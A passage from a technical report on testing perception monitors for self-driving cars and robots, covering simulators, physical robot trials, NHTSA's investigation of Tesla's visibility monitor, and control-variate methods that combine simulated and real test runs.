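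Translation is riskier for monitor tests. The translator learns to produce images that resemble its real examples, and if those show only clear roads, it may thin out simulated fog or turn a sofa into asphalt. The test would then penalize the monitor for missing a hazard that is no longer in the image. The translator could also leave artifacts in every image, which would raise all the novelty scores.

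Another approach is to build the simulator from recordings of real drives. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs a scene from the camera and laser-scanner data of a single drive. It stores the fixed background and each moving vehicle separately, so a user can remove a car, change its path or add a new one. It can also show the scene from positions the recording car never occupied, which a closed-loop test requires.

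To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and takes samples along it. Each sample i has a list of features fᵢ and an opacity αᵢ between 0 and 1. The pixel's features are the weighted sum

f = Σ wᵢfᵢ, with wᵢ = αᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

so a sample counts for less if something opaque lies in front of it. With opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the weights are 0.10, 0.72 and 0.16, and the second sample dominates. Another network turns the features into the final image. For sides of a vehicle that the recording never showed, the program relies on what it has learned from other vehicles.

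Yang and colleagues report that their simulator comes closer than earlier camera simulators to reproducing how detection, motion forecasting and planning behave on real data. This is promising for monitors because the reconstruction starts with the texture and lighting of real images. The reconstruction also provides the distances needed for the fog scattering model.

However, the reconstruction is less reliable further from the recorded path. If the lane-keeping car drifts towards the verge, the images may get worse as the driving does. A novelty monitor could then raise a timely alarm because of rendering faults, and the test would overstate how well the monitor warns of a real departure from the lane.

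Mixed reality avoids this by keeping the real images and adding only the hazard. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka et al., 2023) applies this method to a full-size two-seater electric car. The program draws virtual pedestrians and obstacles into the camera images in real time, with shadows that match the sun's actual position, and hides the parts that real objects would block. The car drives on a real test track, and if it fails to brake for a hazard, it can hit only a virtual object.

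Researchers compared a driving system made of separate modules with a single network trained on human driving. The modular system hit a jaywalker in 12.5% of runs and the network in 87.5%. When the pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, the modular system hit them in 96% of runs and the network in 58%. Causing this many pedestrian collisions would be unacceptable in any other physical test.

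For a monitor, the main advantage is that the nominal images are real, so the false-alarm rate between hazards should be realistic. The virtual pedestrian may still have telltale edges or textures, so the test needs a control with familiar objects, as tests with pasted objects do. The method is also less suited to fog or low sun, which change the whole image.

### Alarms on physical robots

These driving and runway results mostly concern accuracy, collisions or departures from the road. Stocco and colleagues came closest to testing a monitor, but they did not set an alarm threshold and count alarms on the physical car. Two studies of other robots measured a monitor's performance on hardware.

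*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a humanoid robot that reads the robot's joint and motion sensors 50 times a second, not a camera. The monitor learns normal movement in a simulator and scores how improbable each new reading is. It raises an alarm if any sensor's score, or the average over all sensors, is well above the highest value seen during calibration.

The team calibrated the physical robot's thresholds on three one-minute runs of normal operation. They explain that thresholds from simulated data would make the monitor respond to the sim-to-real gap itself. This would help find configuration errors, but the constant alarms would hide new faults.

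They then ran 78 physical trials, 63 of them with a fault or disturbance such as a push, an extra load or a failed motor. The table shows the monitor's results without an additional check for out-of-range readings. In the simulator, each method's threshold allowed false alarms in 0.5% of runs.

| Monitor | Faults caught, simulator | Faults caught, robot | False alarms, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 75% | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
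| LSTM-VAE (a recurrent autoencoder) | 32% | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Isolation Forest | 18% | 16 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Deep SVDD | 14% | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 |

The simulator correctly identified the best monitor, by a wide margin. It did not predict Deep SVDD's false alarms, which occurred in 60% of normal runs on the robot. The catch rates in simulation and on the robot are hard to compare because the mix of faults differed and the thresholds came from different data. Fifteen normal runs are also too few to confirm a low false-alarm rate. RAPT had one false alarm, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 30%. Showing that the rate is under 0.5% would take about 600 runs without a false alarm.

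*SAFECAST* (2026) is closer to the perception problem because it detects failures in robots controlled by networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One version of its detector was trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs, and another was trained and calibrated on real runs. On real robots, the simulation-trained version had the higher F1 score (0.523 compared with 0.478), perhaps because a simulator can provide many more failures to learn from. It also scored higher on a cumulative form of AUROC (0.410 compared with 0.228), but if that measure has the usual scale, both versions ranked failures worse than chance.

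## Recorded field failures of perception monitors

Monitor failures on public roads usually become known only if a crash follows. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating nine Tesla crashes in which a perception monitor may have missed poor visibility or warned too late. Its documents describe the suspected failures in some detail.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

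Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which drives the car under human supervision and perceives the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This system is a perception monitor, whatever score it uses, because it is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and to warn the driver.

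*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that NHTSA started with. In each, a car with FSD engaged crashed after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. At that stage, NHTSA asked broadly whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility.

By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and the alleged defect was now that the monitor itself failed to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of a defect investigation. The notice opening that analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

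In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so a perception error coincided with a missing or late alarm.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way. The investigation is an engineering analysis, which examines an alleged defect but does not establish that one exists.

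Tesla has not made public how it validated the monitor. It may have used artificial fog, recorded drives or something else, so the crashes are not evidence that synthetic tests misled its engineers. NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to judge the validation. For two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requested the size of the training and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold, and the counts of correct and incorrect alarms. These requests suggest that part of the monitor is a trained classifier. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

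### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's later analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and it apparently would not have changed the other six.

Nine cases are also too few to estimate a rate. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Tesla made this assessment after the fact, and it knew about at least the fatal crash when it began the work. Crashes after the update would be a better test.

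NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents, which might serve this purpose. In March, however, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency says it is concerned about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated".

Tesla has also changed how its software uses the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it claimed that a method it calls direct photon-counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of this change. A threshold set on the old images may be wrong for the new ones, even if the new images are better.

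### Glare, fog and dust

Common Corruptions includes fog but not sun glare or dust, the other two conditions NHTSA names. Its closest corruption to glare is brightness, which lightens the whole image, whereas a low sun can wash out one part and leave the rest sharp.

A monitor that averages its score over the image could easily miss a small patch of glare. In the SelfOracle example, the average reconstruction error on nominal images was 0.038 and the threshold was near 0.065. If glare covers 5% of the image and makes the error there five times as large, the average rises only to about 0.046. The monitor raises no alarm, even if the washed-out patch contains the car ahead.

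Dust scatters light much as fog does, but it often forms a dense local cloud. A car can go from clear air to almost no visibility within a second or two, and a set of separate still images cannot reproduce that change.

NHTSA's summaries don't break down the nine crashes by condition, so a tester can't use them to decide how much weight to give each condition.

The agency also asks about severity in more useful terms than levels 1 to 5. It requests the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with any physical measures Tesla has, such as visibility range or fog density.

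### How long before the crash the alert comes

Much of the alleged defect concerns timing. NHTSA asks Tesla for a series of intervals, and each requires a different kind of record:

| Interval | What a test has to record |
|---|---|
| From the obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it | When the fog, dust or glare became visible, judged independently of the monitor |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | The software's decisions over time |
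| From detection to the driver's alert | What the car displayed or sounded, and when |
| From the alert to disengagement | When the software gave up control |
| From the last visibility alert to the crash | The time of impact |

A single-frame test can't measure any of these, because it records only whether the score for an image exceeds the threshold. In an invented example, the lane-keeping car enters a dust cloud at 100 km/h with a stopped lorry 150 m ahead, which it would reach in 5.4 seconds at that speed. If the driver relies on the alert, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the alert must come within about 1.9 seconds of entering the cloud for the car to stop in time.

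Suppose the monitor flags every dusty frame but, to avoid false alarms, the software waits for three seconds of unbroken high scores before alerting the driver. The monitor would catch 100% of dusty frames in a single-frame test, but the car would hit the lorry at about 74 km/h.

A shorter wait would warn the driver sooner but also cause more false alarms. NHTSA therefore asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of missed cases. Simulated drives can measure part of the delay. Cai and Koutsoukos did this with heavy rain in CARLA, but they measured only up to the monitor's alarm and did not include a driver.

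According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency wants to know the reasons for the change and see any studies of its effect on safety. Such a change does not affect the monitor's novelty scores or AUROC, but a driver might notice the alert later or not at all.

In CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, a congressman cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. A silent yellow alert would not help a sleeping driver, however early it came.

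### What testers find hard to simulate

Testers at other companies have explained why such conditions are hard to reproduce. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving systems. The interviewees considered perception especially hard to test because many environmental factors affect it and its errors carry over into planning and control.

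Two of them, a system analyst at a vehicle manufacturer in Sweden and a senior engineer at a technology company in Britain, said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully. Glare involves all of these. More generally, the participants thought a simulator could be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing what it perceives.

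Some hoped for better results from 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from photographs as many soft coloured blobs, but noted that it still has trouble with physical materials and reflections. The British engineer added that a network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer. A monitor that reads the network's features could need a new threshold, even if the simulated images were perfect.

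In their interviews, Song and colleagues heard of no established method for deciding when test scenarios are realistic or comprehensive enough. The study had only nine participants, seven of whom were people the researchers already knew or contacts from earlier collaborations. The researchers also did not check the participants' accounts against test records. Still, the difficulties these practitioners described fit the measured gaps between simulated and physical tests of cameras.

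### Failure labels from ordinary driving

Real drives can provide failure labels without any crashes. In an early example, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used about 150,000 video sequences from a car in Switzerland. Their network predicted the steering angle and speed from the video and the car's recent movements, and they got failure labels by comparing its predictions with what the human driver did.

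They labelled a moment as a failure if the predicted steering-wheel angle or speed was too far off, with limits ranging from 5° and 2 km/h to 10° and 5 km/h. They then trained a monitor to predict whether a failure would occur now or within the next two seconds. They split the data into three equal parts, one for training the driving network, one for training the monitor and one for testing both, because the driving network would have made too few errors on its own training data to give realistic labels.

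Hecker and colleagues let the monitor choose which parts of the drive to hand to a human, and compared this with handing over at regular intervals. They report a safety gain of 19% with the strictest limits and 154% with the loosest when the human drove a quarter of the time. If the gain compares the failures that remain, regular handovers would leave 75% of failures, and the monitor would leave about 63% with the strictest limits and 30% with the loosest. The monitor also did better than a dropout-based uncertainty score, which was not trained on failures.

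The main advantage of such labels is that nobody has to identify the cause of a failure. If the human slows to 40 km/h in fog and the network proposes 60, the moment counts as a failure even if no one has labelled the fog. A test set built this way also has the real mix of conditions on the roads where the car drove.

The labels record disagreement between the network and the driver, which isn't always dangerous. Many of the failures were at intersections, partly because the network wasn't given the driver's route. If the driver turned right and the network would have gone straight, both choices may have been safe. Like other offline data, the recordings can't show which errors would have led to a crash. The two-second window includes the present moment, so an alarm could count as correct even if it came at the same time as the failure.

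Car makers can collect similar labels when drivers take over from the software, but outsiders need to know which takeovers are counted to interpret the results. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that its new version improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the new version with.

### Missing crashes and missing labels

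The record of nine crashes among more than three million cars is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

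Drivers are unlikely to report the failures missing from these records. NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis. It learned of seven of the nine crashes from the media or from reports filed under a standing federal order on automated-driving crashes, and of the other two from the manufacturer. A driver who gets no warning may not know that the car has a visibility monitor, let alone that it failed. If the driver brakes in time, the failure may go unreported.

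Missing labels can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a company's cars have 100 crashes in glare, and the monitor raised an alarm in 40 of them. If nobody has labelled the glare, an engineer might search the logs for crashes with a visibility alarm. The search finds the 40 crashes in which the monitor worked and misses the 60 in which it raised no alarm. To find the other 60, someone has to review the video or use weather and sun-position data that do not depend on the monitor.

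Even complete videos and logs would be hard to obtain and use. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees had trouble getting complete logs from test vehicles, and another described occasional critical failures that testers could not easily reproduce. The public sees even less, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from the redacted federal records.

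The count also depends on which crashes are considered relevant. Tesla's safety report includes a crash if FSD was active in the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's July request uses 15 seconds. If the monitor made FSD disengage in a dust cloud eight seconds before a crash, only the 15-second window would include it. Sometimes it is unclear whether the software was on. In the October 2026 crash described by Digital Trends, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California, and the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. The investigators had not independently confirmed this, and the police had not released the software version.

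Engineers could not calculate the monitor's catch rate even from a complete list of crashes, because the list would omit cases where an alarm came in time and the driver avoided a crash. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help estimate how often crashes occur. To estimate the catch rate, engineers would also need to know how often the cameras were impaired and how often the monitor responded. They would need separate figures for each software version, and Tesla began rolling out a new version in November 2026 that it says upgrades every part of the driving network.

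## Combining simulated and real tests in one estimate

Engineers may be able to collect only a few dozen real failures with trustworthy labels, and so few leave a monitor's miss rate very uncertain. If the monitor misses a share m of all failures, the probability that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect record is the solution of

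(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 30, this gives 9.5%, so a monitor that caught all 30 failures could still miss almost one in ten. One miss among the 30 would raise the limit to 14.9%. The monitor would have to catch 59 failures out of 59 to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to bring it below 1%. These limits assume that the failures are independent, and thirty frames from the same foggy drive may provide little more evidence than one.

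A simulator can supply thousands of failures, but the monitor's miss rate measured in simulation may be wrong. Testers can use a small set of real runs to estimate and correct this error. How much this helps depends on a correlation that is easy to confuse with the one most studies report.

### The sim-to-real correlation coefficient

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether a simulator ranks robot navigation networks correctly. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and loaded the scans into a simulator. Nine networks steered a small wheeled robot along the same routes in the real room and in the simulated one, with 405 runs in each. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

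Their sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the nine simulated results and the nine real ones. They calculated it for the success rate and for a path score, which also penalises detours.

| Simulator setting | Coefficient, success rate | Coefficient, path score | Pairs in the wrong order, path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Adjusted | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

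The main fault was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stops on contact, and networks had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts. With sliding on, all but one of the networks succeeded almost every time, so the simulated success rate was a poor guide to which was better. Switching off the sliding largely solved the problem.

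Kadian and colleagues chose the adjusted setting because it gave the highest coefficient for these nine networks, so it might give a lower one for others. Even without that selection, the 95% confidence interval around 0.844 would run from about 0.41 to 0.97, because there are only nine networks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.96, for several control networks, between simulated results and results on 752 real tasks in which robots picked up objects.

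These coefficients are measured across models, as are the correlations between segmentation networks' results on synthetic and real images. Estimating one monitor's miss rate requires a different correlation, ρ, measured across test cases for that monitor.

For example, suppose a monitor fails to flag an error in 20 of 100 real drives and in 20 of the 100 simulated copies. If these are the same 20 drives, ρ is 1. If 12 of them are the same, ρ is 0.5, and if only four are, ρ is 0. The simulator gets the overall failure rate right in all three cases, but it correctly identifies all the drives where the monitor fails only in the first.

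### Deriving the estimate from paired runs

A paired run is one test case carried out both on the road and in the simulator. Let F be 1 if the real drive contains a perception error that the monitor doesn't flag, and 0 otherwise. Let G be the same for the simulated copy. With n pairs and many additional simulated drives, the combined estimate is

μ̂ = F̄ + β(Ḡ′ − Ḡ)

F̄ and Ḡ are the real and simulated averages over the pairs, and Ḡ′ is the average over the additional simulated drives. If Ḡ′ is higher than Ḡ, the paired drives were probably easier than usual, so the formula raises the real average. The factor β sets the size of this correction. A simulator that exaggerates every rate by five points doesn't distort the estimate, because the five points are in both Ḡ′ and Ḡ and cancel.

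Statisticians call G a control variate. When simulated drives are plentiful, Ḡ′ is practically a constant, and the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (σ² − 2β·Cov(F, G) + β²σ_G²)/n

where σ² is the variance of F and σ_G² that of G. This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/σ_G². Substituting that value, and using ρ = Cov(F, G)/(σσ_G), gives

Var(μ̂) = (σ²/n)(1 − ρ²)

Real runs alone would have a variance of σ²/n, so n pairs are worth n/(1 − ρ²) real runs. If there are only k additional simulated drives, ρ² shrinks by the factor k/(k + n). For 200 pairs, this gives:

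| Correlation ρ | Worth in real runs, 2,000 additional simulated drives | Worth in real runs, unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 297 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 759 | 1,053 |
| 0.99 | 1,835 | 10,050 |

A weak correlation is therefore almost worthless, however many drives the engineers simulate.

In an invented example, the lane-keeping car makes 200 paired drives. The monitor misses an error in 24 of the real drives (12%) and 30 of the simulated ones (15%), including 22 pairs where it misses one in both. In a very large number of additional simulated drives, it misses an error in 18%. These counts give β = 0.72 and ρ = 0.79. The combined estimate is 12% + 0.72 × (18% − 15%), or about 14.2%. It is as precise as an estimate from about 540 real drives alone, and the margin of error falls from 4.5 percentage points to 2.7.

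### Savings on cars and robots

Two research groups published methods of this kind in 2025. *Sim2Val*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues, applies the control-variate formula to cars and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, applies a related method to a robot arm that picks up and moves objects.

| System and measure | Pairs | Correlation ρ | Reported gain |
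|---|---|---|---|
| Car, nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Worth 807 real runs |
| Robot arm, network trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general-purpose network, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general-purpose network, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

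The result for cars may not carry over to monitors. The simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive, so the simulated traffic probably started almost exactly where the real traffic had been. That alone would make the nearest distances similar. A monitor's alarm can depend on fine image detail, which is harder to reproduce. Because the correlation was so high, the number of simulated runs also limited the gain. With unlimited simulation instead of 781 additional runs, the 138 pairs would have been as informative as nearly 14,000 real runs.

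For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to raise the correlation ρ by training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. Training used 50 of the 200 pairs and raised ρ to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because fewer pairs were left for the estimate. They state that matching this variance without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the training pairs, and counting them reduces the gain to about 6%.

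The less resource-intensive measurement can also come from open-loop tests, in which the surrounding traffic follows a fixed path. Luo and colleagues also used these tests to improve estimates from closed-loop simulation. For one measure in scenes near a long vehicle, 350 pairs of open-loop and closed-loop runs gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone. The method can therefore use offline results even where they predict driving poorly on their own.

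The two results for the general-purpose robot network show how much ρ depends on the mix of test cases. The fourth starting position was harder than the others, in the simulator and in reality. Including it gave a correlation of 0.59, but among the other three positions the simulator results did not predict which trials would go badly. Similarly, a driving simulator might show that fog is worse than clear weather without showing which foggy drives the monitor will miss. The correlation would then be fairly high on a test that mixes fog and clear weather, but close to zero on a test in fog alone.

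Badithela and colleagues saved less than the roughly one-half that the control-variate formula predicts at ρ = 0.72. Part of the difference arises because they fixed β at 1. If F and G have the same variance σ², the variance of the combined estimate is then 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, which is lower than that of real runs alone only when ρ exceeds 0.5.

The rest of the difference in width comes largely from a guarantee that holds for small samples. The control-variate interval used by Luo and colleagues treats a variance estimated from the pairs as exact. Badithela and colleagues tested such intervals using one simulator setting in place of reality, so that they could check the intervals against the true average. As they added simulated trials, the intervals became less likely to contain that average. A team with 60 pairs is probably better off with the wider, guaranteed interval, especially for a safety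 claim.

### Using paired runs for a monitor's miss rate

None of these studies estimates a monitor's miss rate. The nearest, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), uses control variates to estimate how likely a system is to fail in scenarios close to a given one, but it doesn't address whether a monitor would flag those failures.

The method could still estimate a miss rate, which is the share of drives with an unflagged error divided by the share with any perception error. In the lane-keeping example, 14.2% of drives have an unflagged error, so if 40% have any perception error, the miss rate is about 36%. The engineers can estimate both shares from the same pairs, but the uncertainty in each affects the miss rate.

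The method is harder to use with good monitors because they miss few real failures. Suppose the monitor catches the error in all 30 real failures, as in the opening example. F is then 0 in every pair, so its covariance with G is 0 and so is β. The formula returns a miss rate of zero with an estimated variance of zero, but the true miss rate could still be 9.5%, and even a million simulated failures would not change that. If the monitor misses two or three failures, the estimated correlation depends on those few cases and is hardly more reliable.

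A graded measure, such as the delay between a perception error and the alarm, avoids this because it varies from run to run even if the monitor catches every error. The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor shows how important delay can be, and paired runs could make the estimate of average delay much more precise. But an average of one second can include a few alarms that come five seconds late. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which estimates averages, not worst cases.

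### What pairing requires

The real runs have to be a random sample of the cases the estimate is meant to cover. If engineers choose the drives that looked most dangerous in the simulator, the estimate won't apply to ordinary drives. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represents interesting or safety-critical situations.

The simulated copy needs the same road, starting position and weather as the real drive, so someone has to measure conditions such as fog density or the sun's position at the time. The copy can't be exact, and small differences can change the outcome, so Badithela and colleagues ran each simulated trial from 20 slightly different starting points and averaged the results. Real runs also vary, and if the same drive sometimes ends in a missed error and sometimes doesn't, no simulator can reach a correlation of 1 with the real results.

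A simulator built from real recordings still needs to be checked against physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, stress that including real content does not establish that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. The Donkey Car experiments, with 285 pairs of simulated and physical runs, provide the kind of data that could show whether they do.

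New software usually calls for new pairs of simulated and real tests, because both the monitor's real misses and their correlation with its simulated misses may change. According to Luo and colleagues, however, logs from an earlier version of the system can replace the simulator results in the combined estimate, provided that the two versions tend to do poorly in the same cases.

The most serious failure occurs when the real sample is missing a condition. Suppose a tenth of the drives the car will face are in dense fog, but none of the 200 paired drives are. The monitor fails to flag an error in 20% of simulated dense-fog drives but would fail to in 70% of real ones. Even if the simulator is right about every other condition, the combined estimate with β = 1 is too low by 0.1 × 50 = 5 percentage points. More simulated drives would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

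Even a random sample can miss a condition entirely. One that occurs in 0.5% of drives has a 37% chance of being absent from 200 random drives. Engineers can guard against this by listing the conditions in the real sample and making a separate estimate for each. With no real drives in dense fog, the rate for that condition could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. This adds as much as ten percentage points of uncertainty to the overall rate, and only real drives in dense fog can reduce it.

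### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Vehicle regulators already accept simulation as part of the evidence for approval if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. Much of this regulatory work takes place at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe. Regulators use the term "virtual toolchain" for all the models and programs behind a simulated test.

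UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems that leave the driver responsible. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, also on EUR-Lex, set criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results and specifically mention results from virtual toolchains.

A broader UN regulation for automated driving would require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

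The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This lets manufacturers present a combined estimate but leaves much to the approval authority's judgment. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a monitor, that document could include the number of paired runs, the correlation and the conditions with no real runs.

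Regulators have not yet settled some of the figures that such a document would need. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the subjects still requiring agreement at a UNECE workshop on virtual testing in May 2026. The workshop covered virtual testing of vehicles in general, but most participants wanted to build on the text for automated driving. Experts were also still drafting guidance on what evidence would satisfy the new driving rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

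Aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, Issue 02 of its concept paper, for systems that assist people or work with them. A proposed Issue 03 would extend it to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to more autonomous systems. EASA first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. The proposal sets out a general framework, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to the different branches of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed the first proposal and the proposed Issue 03 among its main documents on AI.
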